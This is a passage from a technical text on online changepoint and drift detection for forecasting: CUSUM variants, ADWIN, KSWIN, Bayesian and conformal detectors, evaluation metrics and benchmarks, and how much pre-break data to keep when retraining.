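The Page-Hinkley test, common in data-stream software, replaces the known level with a running average. Each new value triggers four steps:

1. Update the average ȳₜ of all values since monitoring began.
2. Add yₜ − ȳₜ − a to a cumulative sum that has no floor.
3. Record the lowest value the sum has reached so far.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum is now more than b above that lowest value.

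If a fixed level replaces ȳₜ, the gap in step 4 equals Gₜ. The running average makes the test easier to start, but it slows detection because it absorbs part of the shift. Suppose the first 80 days averaged exactly 100 and the gap was zero on day 80. After the seven values above, the Page-Hinkley gap is 48.2, just short of the threshold that CUSUM has already crossed. The delay is greater for small breaks, because the average has more time to move toward the new level.

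*Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) describes a related detector with a fixed reference, the average error over a training period. The detector subtracts this average from each new error, adds up the differences, and finds the largest gap between the current sum and any earlier one. It compares this gap with a threshold that rises over time, instead of using an allowance. The rate of increase is chosen to limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

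### Comparing windows: ADWIN and KSWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and shortens it when the older and newer parts disagree. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* lists it among the most popular window methods. In the basic form that *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes, the algorithm works as follows:

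1. Add the new value to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁.
3. Compare the two averages at each split.
4. If any gap exceeds its threshold, report a change and drop the older part.

For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

ε = √[(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) / 2],

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution.

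That generality makes ADWIN less sensitive. Suppose all values in the running example lie between 50 and 150, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.05, detecting a change at the split after day 80 requires a gap of 53 in the original units, so d = 20 goes unnoticed. A less cautious version of the threshold, common in software, also uses the window's variance. With it, ADWIN detects a gap of 20 after about 48 days, compared with an average of four for CUSUM. The comparison favours CUSUM, which is given the old level and the noise in advance. ADWIN is better suited to long streams of naturally bounded values, such as a classifier's record of right and wrong answers. When it raises an alarm, it also supplies a candidate training window.

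KSWIN, from 2020, compares whole distributions instead of averages. A typical configuration keeps 100 values:

1. Take the newest 30 values as the recent sample.
2. Draw 30 values at random from the older 70.
3. For every level, compute the share of each sample at or below it, and find the largest difference between the two shares. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. Report a change if the distance exceeds √(−ln α / 30), where α sets the sensitivity, and then discard the older values.

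With α = 0.005 the threshold is 0.42. In the running example, two normal distributions whose means differ by d = 20 have a distance of 0.68, but just after a break the recent sample still contains mostly old values. The underlying distance passes 0.42 only once 19 of the 30 recent values come from the new regime. For d = 5 it never exceeds 0.20. KSWIN can in principle also detect changes in spread, but doubling the standard deviation gives a distance of only 0.16, so 30 values are far too few. Since the test runs again with every new value, α is not the probability of a false alarm over a month or a year.

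### Bayesian online changepoint detection

The detectors above give a yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead compute a probability for every possible date of the latest break. They work with the run length, the time since that break. Their prior is a hazard rate H, the probability that a new regime begins at any given step. A hazard of 1/250 means that breaks come every 250 days on average. The user also chooses a prior distribution for the level of a new regime. Each observation triggers an update:

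1. For every run length, compute how probable the new value was, given only the data from that run.
2. Multiply the run length's current probability by that figure.
3. Move a share 1 − H of the result to a run length one day longer, and the remaining share H to run length zero.
4. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1.
5. Update the estimated level for each run length, and forecast the next value by averaging the separate forecasts with these probabilities as weights.

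Suppose the old regime has 80 days of data averaging exactly 100, and each new day's value is exactly 120. The noise has a known standard deviation of 10, and the prior for a new level is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. With H = 1/250, the probability of a new regime starts at 0.4%, rises to 0.9% after the first day, and reaches 5%, 22%, 60% and 89% over the next four days. The forecast rises to about 105 after three days and 117 after five, so a user can benefit from the method without ever declaring a break.

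The result depends strongly on the settings. If the hazard H is 1/25, the probability after three days is 75% instead of 22%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) therefore treats the hazard as a sensitivity control. According to *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure* (2019), badly chosen parameters worsen both the run-length estimates and the forecasts. An alarm still needs a cutoff, such as 90%, which determines the false-alarm rate only if the model and its priors are right.

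The list of run lengths grows by one every day. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely ones once their combined probability falls below, say, 1 in 10,000. The average computation per step then depends on the typical length of a run, not on the length of the whole history.

### Conformal test martingales

CUSUM needs assumptions about the data before and after the change, which *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) considers very strong, since users rarely know either distribution. Conformal test martingales replace them with one assumption, exchangeability: without a break, every ordering of the data is equally probable. The detector then bets against that assumption. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use this procedure:

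1. Compute a score for each observation, for example the outcome minus the prediction.
2. Find the p-value of the newest score, which is its rank among all scores so far, divided by their number. A random number breaks ties.
3. Bet on whether the p-value will be high or low. Starting from a capital of 1, multiply the capital each time by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high values, −1 for low values and 0 for no bet.
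4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches c.

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the bets are fair. The probability of the capital ever reaching c is then at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. With c = 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring lasts. By contrast, a CUSUM with an average run length of 465 days will eventually raise a false alarm.

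The user doesn't know in advance which way to bet, so Vovk and colleagues split the capital equally among the three values of ε and redistribute 1% of it at each step, which lets the strategy change direction. No bet multiplies the capital by more than 1.5, so capital that starts at 1 needs at least 12 observations to reach 100, however large the break is.

A more serious weakness is that the capital shrinks during long quiet periods. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, it typically fell by a factor of about 50 every 1,000 observations, and after a later break it must first recover those losses. They therefore add a CUSUM version, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown c-fold since any earlier moment. Its guarantee is weaker because, although the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations, a false alarm at some point is no longer unlikely.

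In time series, seasonal or autocorrelated errors violate exchangeability even without a break, so the capital may grow because the forecaster has always missed a weekly pattern. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches to avoid violations unrelated to the change of interest. Shuffling removes the order within a batch but does not remove cycles longer than the batch, and the detector has to wait for each batch to fill.

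### What to monitor

Any of these detectors can run on several signals:

| Signal | When it becomes available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Often before the outcome | A change in how the outcome depends on them |
| Raw target | With each outcome | Breaks smaller than the seasonal swings |
| Residuals of a separate reference model | With each outcome | Patterns the reference model has absorbed |
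| Realised forecast errors | One horizon after the forecast | Breaks the forecaster has already adapted to |

Monitoring a model's inputs doesn't require outcomes, which helps when outcomes arrive late. But Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, write that monitoring distributions has drawbacks, including more false alarms and a need for more data. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. A detector based only on how far each wine's measurements lay from the training data raised its alarm after a median of 29 wines, compared with 70 for one based on the errors of a random forest. However, the input detector would have raised its alarm just as quickly if the model had predicted the quality of red wines well.

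The raw target is the simplest signal to monitor, but its regular patterns act as noise that makes a shift harder to detect. Adding a weekly cycle with a standard deviation of 20 to the running example raises the total standard deviation from 10 to 22, so a shift of d = 20 shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 0.9. Grundy and colleagues simulated seasonal series with a level shift and ran one detector on the raw data and another on the errors of an automatically selected ARMA model. Such a model predicts from past values and past errors. The error-based detector found the shifts more often and much sooner.

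A detector that monitors forecast errors also doesn't need to model the new regime. Grundy and colleagues monitored the monthly share of English emergency admissions related to gallstones. A detector that fits a seasonal model after a break would have needed at least 24 months of post-break data. Their detector raised an alarm four months after the break that an earlier retrospective study had found, or two months after it when using squared errors. They also applied the detector to a Royal Mail delivery office's forecast errors, without having the parcel volumes or the forecasts, and it flagged 2 December 2020 as the start of the Christmas peak.

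When a forecaster adapts quickly, its errors may shrink before they trigger an alarm. Simple exponential smoothing moves its forecast by a fraction α of each error, so after a level shift of size d, the average error is d on the first day, (1 − α)d on the second and (1 − α)²d on the third. With α = 0.3 and d = 20, the errors average 20, 14, 9.8, 6.9 and 4.8 over the first five days. After subtracting the allowance of 5 from each, the positive amounts total about 31, well short of the threshold of 50. Grundy and colleagues consider this acceptable because the forecaster has already recovered. Someone who wants to know when the process changed should instead monitor a reference model that doesn't use recent values, like the one used to date the fall in French electricity demand.

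A break that shifts the average error is easier to detect when the errors keep their sign. For d = 5, the average error in the running example rises by half a standard deviation, while the average squared error rises from 100 to 125, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of a squared error. When Vovk and colleagues used absolute errors instead of signed ones, the median delay rose from 70 wines to 222 for the random forest and from 55 to 88 for a neural network. Squared errors remain useful for variance breaks, which leave the average error at zero. In one simulated example from Grundy and colleagues, monitoring squared errors detected a jump in variance after seven observations, although the exponential smoothing model's forecasts had stayed unbiased.

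A team that deploys a new 30-day-ahead forecaster today won't see its first error for 30 days. Errors from the old forecaster can reveal a break much sooner, because each new outcome can be compared with a forecast made 30 days earlier. For the first 30 days after a break, those forecasts all predate it, so their errors contain the full shift. But consecutive 30-day-ahead errors reflect many of the same shocks, so they are strongly autocorrelated and again lead to false alarms. A team can avoid this by monitoring one-day-ahead errors, even if the business never uses one-day forecasts. If the target is total sales over the next 30 days, the complete outcome isn't known until those 30 days have passed, so daily sales are a better signal.

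### Telling an outlier from a break

Suppose one day in the running example is 150 and the next returns to 100. CUSUM adds 45 on the first day, so the alarm sounds if the sum was already above 5. Otherwise, the sum takes about nine ordinary days to fall back to zero. With the settings above, the Bayesian detector recovers faster. Its probability of a new regime jumps to 97%, then falls to 27% after one ordinary day and 9% after two.

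Capping each day's contribution makes CUSUM less vulnerable to isolated extreme values. If values above 130 count as 130, one day adds at most 25, and the sum takes at least three days to rise from zero to the alarm threshold. The cap slightly delays detection of large breaks and hardly affects detection of small ones.

The errors that follow a first large error help identify its cause. With little noise, an outlier gives errors such as 20, 0, 0; a level break gives 20, 20, 20; and a trend break gives 20, 40, 60. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) base a procedure on these patterns in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*. After a large error, they add an impulse indicator, a variable equal to 1 on that date and 0 otherwise, which treats the observation as an outlier. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, they test whether a single step or a broken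 trend can replace the indicators for the two dates.

In simulations with 80 observations before a trend break, a change in slope of four noise standard deviations per period produced a significant indicator at the first observation after the break more than 90% of the time. A change half that size reached the same rate at the second observation. The procedure also found a series of trend breaks in UK consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, most of them after two large errors. It suits breaks that are large relative to the noise. For d = 5 in the running example, two positive errors in a row have a probability of about 48% after the break and 25% without one, so a second positive error adds very little evidence of a break.

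### Monitoring thousands of series

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one series becomes a burden across many. Monitoring 1,000 independent daily series, each with an average run length of 465 days between false alarms, produces about two false alarms a day, or 785 a year. If 1% of the series break each year, only about one alarm in 80 is genuine.

Raising the threshold from 50 to about 77 cuts false alarms across the 1,000 series to roughly one a week, but it lengthens the average detection delay from 10 to 16 days for d = 10 and from 38 to 78 days for d = 5. Teams comparing detectors at this scale should first set them to the same average run length without a break, as *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) does for its rainfall warnings. Otherwise a detector may look fast only because its threshold is low.

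Pooling errors across series works better when one cause affects many of them. If all 1,000 series shift by d = 5 and their noise is independent, the standard deviation of their average error is only 0.3, and the shift is obvious within a day. Real errors are rarely independent, because a heatwave or a holiday affects many shops at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two series, the standard deviation of the average is 3.2. The shift is then about 1.6 standard deviations, and a CUSUM scaled to that standard deviation detects it in under six days on average, compared with 38 days for a single series. Pooling hides a break that affects only one shop, so a large operation needs to monitor both the average and the individual series.

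Staff time may be the tighter limit. Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025), in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, report that companies with many unstable data streams often use simple, less accurate models because monitoring better ones takes too much work. They tested an automated alternative on a delivery platform's 15-minute demand forecasts for 32 areas of London. For each area, it tracks one stream of forecast losses, which measure the size of the errors, instead of many streams of inputs. A standard statistical test compares each new batch of losses with a reference batch, which is updated whenever the test finds a shift. An engineer then sees only the areas with an alert and can decide whether to retrain.

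## Measuring how well a detector works

Any detector can catch more breaks if its user tolerates more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to count both the breaks caught and the false alarms. The comparison also needs series in which someone knows, or has decided, where the breaks are.

### Scoring the reported dates

Precision (P) is the share of reported changepoints that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of true changepoints that the detector reports. The F1 score combines them:

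F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.33, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.6.

Noise often moves an estimated date by a few days, so benchmarks count a reported break as correct if it falls within a margin M of the true date. Each true break can match only one report, so three reports around one break count as one correct detection and two false alarms. With M = 0, each near miss in the simulations by Konrad and colleagues would count as both a missed break and a false alarm.

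The covering metric compares segments instead of dates. For every true segment, it finds the reported segment that overlaps it best, and it averages these overlaps, giving longer segments more weight:

Covering = (1/n) × Σ |A| × max |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|.

Here n is the length of the series, A runs over the true segments, and A′ runs over the reported ones. The fraction is the number of days the two segments share divided by the number of days in at least one of them.

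The running example shows how far the metrics can disagree. It has 80 days at the old level and 20 at the new one, so the true changepoint is day 81, the first day at the new level. The table follows *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) in adding day 1 to both the true and the reported changepoints. Without day 1, precision is undefined for a detector that reports nothing.

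| Reported changepoints | F1 with M = 5 | F1 with M = 2 | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Day 84 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Day 97 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Days 41 and 81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A detector that is three days late gets a perfect F1 with a margin of five days, but with a margin of two it scores worse than a detector that reports nothing. Its covering is 0.94 regardless of the margin. F1 and covering also give different rankings in the last row. A false changepoint on day 41 lowers F1 only slightly, but it cuts the longest segment in half, so covering falls below the score for reporting nothing.

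Van den Burg and Williams use a margin of M = 5 observations, which is five days in a daily series. Their shortest series has 15 values, one per decade, so its margin is 50 years.

A third measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between any changepoint in one list and the nearest one in the other. It is 3 for the report of day 84 and 40 for the pair of days 41 and 81. Van den Burg and Williams reject it because a single worst case can hide how many false positives a method reports. *EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside F1 with a margin of ten, and its results support the objection. The paper tested eight detectors on recordings of a honey bee's waggle dance. One based on random forests found every true change, but 84% of its reports were false. Its Hausdorff distance was 31, lower than the 43 of the detector with the best F1.

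### Scoring the alarm

None of these metrics measures how long a detector takes to report a break. Suppose CUSUM raises its alarm on day 84 and correctly dates the break to day 81. F1 and covering are both perfect, but by then the forecaster has made three more forecasts based on the old level.

The natural way to score a detector used for monitoring is by its average detection delay and false alarm rate. The average delay covers only the breaks the detector catches, so it should be reported with the share of breaks missed. For example, a detector that catches three breaks after 10, 10 and 40 days has an average delay of 20 days, while one that catches the first two equally fast but misses the third has an average of 10 days.

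Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates such a detector across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen series with a break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen series without one, counting ties as half. If three series with breaks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without score 0.5 and 0.2, the series with a break has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

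Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so the AUC doesn't help with choosing a threshold and is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployed detector will raise.

### The Turing Change Point Dataset

Van den Burg and Williams wanted to test detectors on real data instead of simulations designed to suit a new method. They collected 37 real series, including oil prices, airport passenger numbers and the flow of the Nile. Eight data scientists and machine-learning researchers marked the abrupt changes, with five assigned to each series. The charts had no dates, values or titles, so the annotators could not rely on their knowledge of events such as the 2008 financial crisis.

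The annotators mostly agreed. When van den Burg and Williams scored each one against the other four, the median score was about 0.9 on F1 and 0.8 on covering. The annotators had the most trouble with seasonality, and two of the five saw no change in a simulated seasonal series with one known change.

Thirteen algorithms were compared with a baseline that never reports a changepoint. Each algorithm was tested with its software's default settings and with "oracle" settings, the best found for each series by a search that used the annotators' answers. The table gives average scores on the univariate series for some of the algorithms.

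| Method | F1, default | F1, oracle | Covering, default | Covering, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 | 0.672 | 0.774 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 | 0.594 | 0.783 |
| RFPOP, designed to resist outliers | 0.476 | 0.870 | 0.341 | 0.784 |
| Wild binary segmentation | 0.365 | 0.482 | 0.264 | 0.366 |
| Kernel changepoint analysis | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.069 | 0.608 |
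| Never report a changepoint | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

With default settings, no algorithm did significantly better than the baseline. This is partly due to the scoring, since the series have few changepoints and the convention about day 1 gives the baseline one correct answer in each. But many algorithms also reported far too many changes. Settings mattered more than the choice among the leading methods. The top four differ by less than 0.03 on oracle F1, while tuning raises RFPOP's score by almost 0.4.

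Nobody can tune a detector this way in practice, because the search needs labels for the series being tested. Jiang and colleagues used a more realistic setup. Their agent, a language model that writes and revises detection code, tuned its detectors on labelled validation data, and the detectors were then tested on unseen data. On the bee dances, the best single detector with hand-picked settings had an F1 of 0.570. The agent averaged 0.635 with one language model, and between 0.496 and 0.576 with three others. Tuning on other data from the same source brought a modest gain at best.

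Some labels are also open to dispute. One daily series from a bank repeats a pattern with abrupt jumps. All five annotators marked no changepoints, although van den Burg and Williams accept that such a series could also be interpreted as having frequent changepoints. With default settings, Bayesian online detection scored 0.047 on this series, which implies that it reported about 40 changepoints. Whether those are errors depends on whether the forecaster already includes a term for the repeating pattern.

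### A larger test on software speed

*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Its 1,154 series record how fast three large software systems ran from version to version, and five annotators with experience in performance engineering marked each one. Across twelve methods, the average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with oracle settings. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 72% to 92%. Binary segmentation again did best with default settings. The study has no baseline that never reports a change, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.70 reflects skill.

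Results with default settings also depended on the data. The average F1 was 0.84 for the system whose series were mostly stationary and often had a single change, and 0.67 and 0.65 for the other two systems. Of the characteristics Costa and colleagues examined, series length best predicted the methods' scores, followed by autocorrelation. Longer series have more points where a method can report a false changepoint.

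The annotators' median agreement was 0.93 on F1, but the individual marks look much less certain. The five annotators marked 5,815 distinct changes in total, of which at least two annotators marked 3,286 and all five marked only 618. F1 can still be high because a mark counts as correct for precision if any one of the other four annotators also made it. If a team has a single analyst label its own history, a second analyst would probably disagree about many of the changes.

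F1 also gives fixed weights to missed breaks and false alarms. The database company MongoDB sets its detector to raise more false alarms because a missed slowdown is worse for it than an unnecessary check. Such a detector can suit its owner's needs and still rank lower by F1.

### The ADIA Lab contests

ADIA Lab, a research institution in Abu Dhabi, avoided disputes over labels by using series with known breaks. Its 2025 contest, CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge*, gave entrants 10,000 labelled synthetic series for training and kept another 20,000 for testing. Each series had roughly 1,000 to 5,000 values and a marked boundary. Entrants gave a score between 0 and 1 for whether the process had changed at that boundary, in its mean, variance, distributional shape, dependence on earlier values or tails. The contest evaluated these scores by ROC AUC.

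Entrants in the ADIA Lab structural break challenge knew the candidate date, as in the Chow test, but not the kind of change. According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge*, the entries in second to tenth place had AUCs between 89.85% and 86.72%. The seventh-placed entrant published the method and reported an AUC of 88.34% on a *Competitions* page that puts the field at 1,842. If the detector's scores for series with and without breaks were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUC would correspond to catching about half the breaks at a false-positive rate of 5%.

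The method, set out in *Structural Break Detection*, is a learned classifier built partly from classical tests:

1. Take the whole series, the parts before and after the boundary, and shorter windows on either side of it.
2. Compute several hundred descriptions of these stretches, such as their variance, entropy and trend, and the ratio of each "after" value to its "before" value.
3. Add the results of classical tests that compare the two sides, including the Mann–Whitney test for a difference in location and the Levene and Bartlett tests for a difference in variance.
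4. Train CatBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict the label from all of these.

Combining the inputs lets the classifier recognise many kinds of break, whereas each test is sensitive to one or two. But the most important input was the index of dispersion (the variance divided by the mean) of the whole series, with 23% of the total importance, while the best-ranked classical test had less than 2%. This index doesn't compare the two sides of the boundary, so part of the classifier's success may come from regularities in how the organisers generated the data, and a shop's sales may not have those regularities.

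Direct comparisons with classical tests are weaker evidence. Another entrant's *Performance Summary* compares 25 detectors on two local validation sets. A tuned version of XGBoost, another program based on decision trees, did best overall. The top two detectors on the first set ranked sixth and tenth on the second, so small differences in these rankings mean little. In the same entrant's *Detailed Analysis*, Welch's t-test reported no breaks and was still right about 70% of the time, because about 70% of the series had none. Accuracy is therefore misleading when breaks are in the minority. The t-test failed partly because of its threshold and partly because it tests only for a change in the mean, and many of the contest's breaks don't change the mean.

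The open benchmark started in December 2025. It continues the 2025 task with new test series, and it scores entries every quarter. The original top ten remain on the leaderboard as fixed reference points. An entry cannot win a prize if its scores have a rank correlation above 95% with those of any of these ten, which discourages copying.

### Scoring every time step

The 2026 edition of CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* no longer gave entrants the exact point where a break might have occurred. Entrants received 1,000 to 5,000 values without a break, followed by 10 to 1,000 more, one at a time. After each new value, they had to state their confidence that a break had already occurred. The data included synthetic and real series, and half the series contained a break, which could fall anywhere in the second part. The contest closed on 1 October, and the winners were due to be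 announced at a symposium on 26–28 October, according to ADIA Lab's *Structural Break* page.

The metric was the time-stratified AUC. At each step t, it compares the series that have already broken with those that have not, and then averages over the steps:

TS-AUC = Σ w(t) × AUC(t) / Σ w(t).

The weight w(t) is the number of broken series multiplied by the number of unbroken ones at that step, among those still running.

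In an example with ten series of 20 days each, five series break on day 11 and the others never break. A detector gives a score of 0 until three days after a break and 1 from then on. Days 1 to 10 have no weight, because no series has broken yet. On days 11 to 13 all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, and on the remaining seven days it is 1. The TS-AUC is (3 × 0.5 + 7) / 10 = 0.85. If the series ran for 100 days after the break instead of ten, the same detector's TS-AUC would be 0.985. The penalty for a three-day delay therefore depends on the number of days scored after the break.

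TS-AUC compares series only within the same day, so a detector can't do well by ignoring the data and using the day number as its score. Because breaks accumulate over time, that detector would get 0.83 in the example if a single AUC were computed over all days and series. Its TS-AUC is 0.5, because every series gets the same score on any given day.

### Detection scores and forecasts

All these metrics treat true breaks as equally important. In the running example, detecting a shift of d = 5 counts as much as detecting one of d = 20. But if the forecaster is refitted on all 100 days, the smaller shift adds 16 to a baseline MSFE of about 100, while the larger one adds 256. A detector that catches nine small shifts and misses one large one has a recall of 90%, yet it can leave the forecaster with larger errors than a detector that catches only the large one.

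## When data from before the break still help

Even when a detector has found a real break and dated it correctly, training only on the data since then can give worse forecasts than ignoring the break, because the smaller sample makes the estimate noisier.

### The trade-off for a simple average

Take a forecaster that predicts the average of its training window. The window contains v₁ days from before the break and v₂ days since. The level has shifted by d, and the daily noise is independent with standard deviation s. The forecast then misses the new level for two reasons:

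- A share v₁/(v₁ + v₂) of the window comes from the old level, which biases the average by that share of d.
- An average of v₁ + v₂ noisy values has a variance of s²/(v₁ + v₂).

Tomorrow's own noise adds s² to the MSFE whatever the window. The rest is the avoidable MSFE, the part that depends on the choice of window:

(v₁/(v₁ + v₂))² d² + s²/(v₁ + v₂).

The running example has 80 old days, 20 new ones and noise with a standard deviation of 10. Training on all 100 days gives an avoidable MSFE of 0.64d² + 1, while training on the last 20 gives 5 for any d. Using the full history is therefore better at d = 2 (3.56 against 5), equal at d = 2.5 and worse at d = 5 (17 against 5).

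Setting the two results equal gives the break-even shift for any sample:

d = s√(1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

This is also the standard error of the estimated shift when the analyst knows the break date. A post-break window is better only if the shift is larger than the typical error in measuring it. The standard errors given earlier for breaks near the end of a sample are therefore also break-even shifts, which fall from 10.1 one day after the break to 1.6 after 80 days. For a shift of d = 5, the full history gives better forecasts for the first four days after the break, and the post-break window gives better ones from the fifth.

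### Partial windows and weights

The window can also start somewhere before the break. Minimising the avoidable MSFE over v₁ gives the best share of old data in the window, s²/(2v₂d²), or all of history if old data make up a smaller share of it. In the example, the best share at d = 2.5 is 40%, or about 13 old days alongside the 20 new ones, which lowers the avoidable MSFE from 5 to 4.0. Adding a single old day to the post-break window lowers the MSFE for any shift below about 10.2, roughly one standard deviation of the noise, but the gain soon becomes negligible as the shift grows. At d = 5, the best window adds two old days and lowers the avoidable MSFE by only 0.25.

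A plain average gives every day in the window the same weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive two weights, one for all old days and one for all new days, that minimise the MSFE when the break's date and size are known. At d = 2.5, each new day gets 3% and each old day 0.5%. Old data still make up 40% of the forecast, but they come from 80 days instead of 13, so more of their noise cancels out. The avoidable MSFE falls to 3.0.

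| Shift d | All 100 days | Last 20 days | Best single window | Old days in that window | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5 | 1.64 | 80 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 5 | 3.44 | 33 | 2.56 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | 13 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 4.75 | 2 | 4.20 |
| 20 | 257 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.94 |

The total MSFE is 100 higher in every case. At d = 2.5, even the best weights only reduce it from 105 to 103, whereas keeping all of history at d = 20 raises it from 105 to 357. With 20 days of new data, discarding useful history adds much less error than ignoring a large break. Discarding it two days after the break would add more error than discarding it after 20, because an average of two values has a variance of 50.

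With several breaks, the newest data may not be the data that should get the largest weight. Suppose the level was 105 for 30 days, then 90 for 50 days, and has been 100 for the last 20. The biases from the two old levels have opposite signs and can cancel. The best weights are about 1.6% for each day at 105, 0.5% for each day at 90 and 1.3% for each day at 100. They reduce the avoidable MSFE to about 1.3, but calculating them requires knowing the exact size of both shifts.

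### The general result for regressions

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, extend the trade-off to regressions with any number of predictors. At the break, the coefficients change from β₁ to β₂ and the variance of the noise may change from σ₁² to σ₂². For given values of the predictors, the MSFE is

σ₂²(1 + B + E),

where B comes from the squared bias and E from the sampling error. Starting the window earlier never lowers B. It lowers E, or at least does not raise it, provided the noise was no stronger before the break than after. The best window contains a larger share of old data if

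- the coefficients changed little,
- the noise variance rose at the break, or
- the post-break sample is short.

In the running example with d = 2.5, the amount of old data worth including depends on how noisy it is. If the standard deviation of the old noise were 5 instead of 10, the best window would contain about 16 old days instead of 13, and the avoidable MSFE would be 3.1 instead of 4.0. If it were 15, no old data would help.

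Pesaran and Timmermann also average over the possible values of a single predictor. If the predictor and the noise are normal with mean zero, and the noise variance σ² does not change, the MSFE is

σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)² × v₁(v₁ + 2) / [v(v + 2)] + σ²/(v − 2),

where ω² is the variance of the predictor and v = v₁ + v₂. For long windows, the second and third terms have almost the same form as the bias and sampling error of a plain average. The formula adds one more condition that favours old data, a predictor that varies little compared with the noise.

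In a regression, how much a break affects today's forecast depends on today's predictors. If better insulation has changed how strongly heating demand responds to cold, for example, that break hardly affects the forecast for a mild day. The best window can therefore differ from one day to the next. With p coefficients, the sampling error is on average about p times as large as for a plain average, so old data help more when the model has many coefficients.

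These results assume a single break, with no further break before the outcome arrives, and noise without autocorrelation. They also assume strictly exogenous predictors, meaning that they are independent of the noise at every date, past and future. This rules out autoregressions, because their predictors are past values, which contain past noise. Pesaran and Timmermann accept that the exogeneity assumption often fails in practice. Without it, adding old data need not increase the bias, so they use simulations to study models that violate it.

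Old data also help estimate whatever did not change. If only the intercept has shifted, the whole sample can still be used to estimate the other coefficients, as long as the regression allows for two intercepts. The same is true of the noise's standard deviation. Twenty days give an estimate with a standard error of about 16%, while all 100 days, with a separate average for each regime, reduce that to 7%. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) warns that a short window from a calm period may understate the uncertainty of forecasts. This is a risk with the 60-month and 120-month rolling windows common in finance.

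### Testing whether a break matters for the forecast

The Chow and sup-Wald tests check for a break of any size. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) propose a test of whether modelling the break lowers the MSFE. Its null hypothesis is that forecasts from the full history and from the post-break window are equally accurate.

For a known date, the test uses the ordinary Wald statistic, which for a change in level is

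W = (estimated shift / its standard error)².

This test differs from the ordinary test only in its critical value. Without a break, W exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples. When the true shift is one standard error, the two forecasts are equally accurate, and W follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution and exceeds 7.00 in 5% of samples. In the running example the standard error is 2.5, so the estimated shift must exceed 2.5 × √7.00 = 6.6, compared with 2.5 × √3.84 = 4.9 for the ordinary test. An estimate of 6 would be significant evidence of a break, but not that dropping the old data improves the forecast.

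Using a test to choose the window can increase forecast error, because the analyst keeps the full history unless the evidence against it is strong. The next table gives the avoidable MSFE in the running example if the analyst uses the last 20 days when the test rejects and all 100 days otherwise.

| True shift d | Always all 100 days | Ordinary test (3.84) | Boot-Pick test (7.00) | Always last 20 days |
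|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 65 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 5 |
| 20 | 257 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The Boot-Pick test does better than the ordinary test when there is no break or only a small one, and worse at d = 5 and d = 10. At d = 5 it keeps the full history about three-quarters of the time, although the post-break window would forecast much better. An analyst who knows when a break occurred may do better to skip the test and use the post-break window. Boot-Pick, the stricter test, suits a search across many series in which most apparent breaks are small or spurious.

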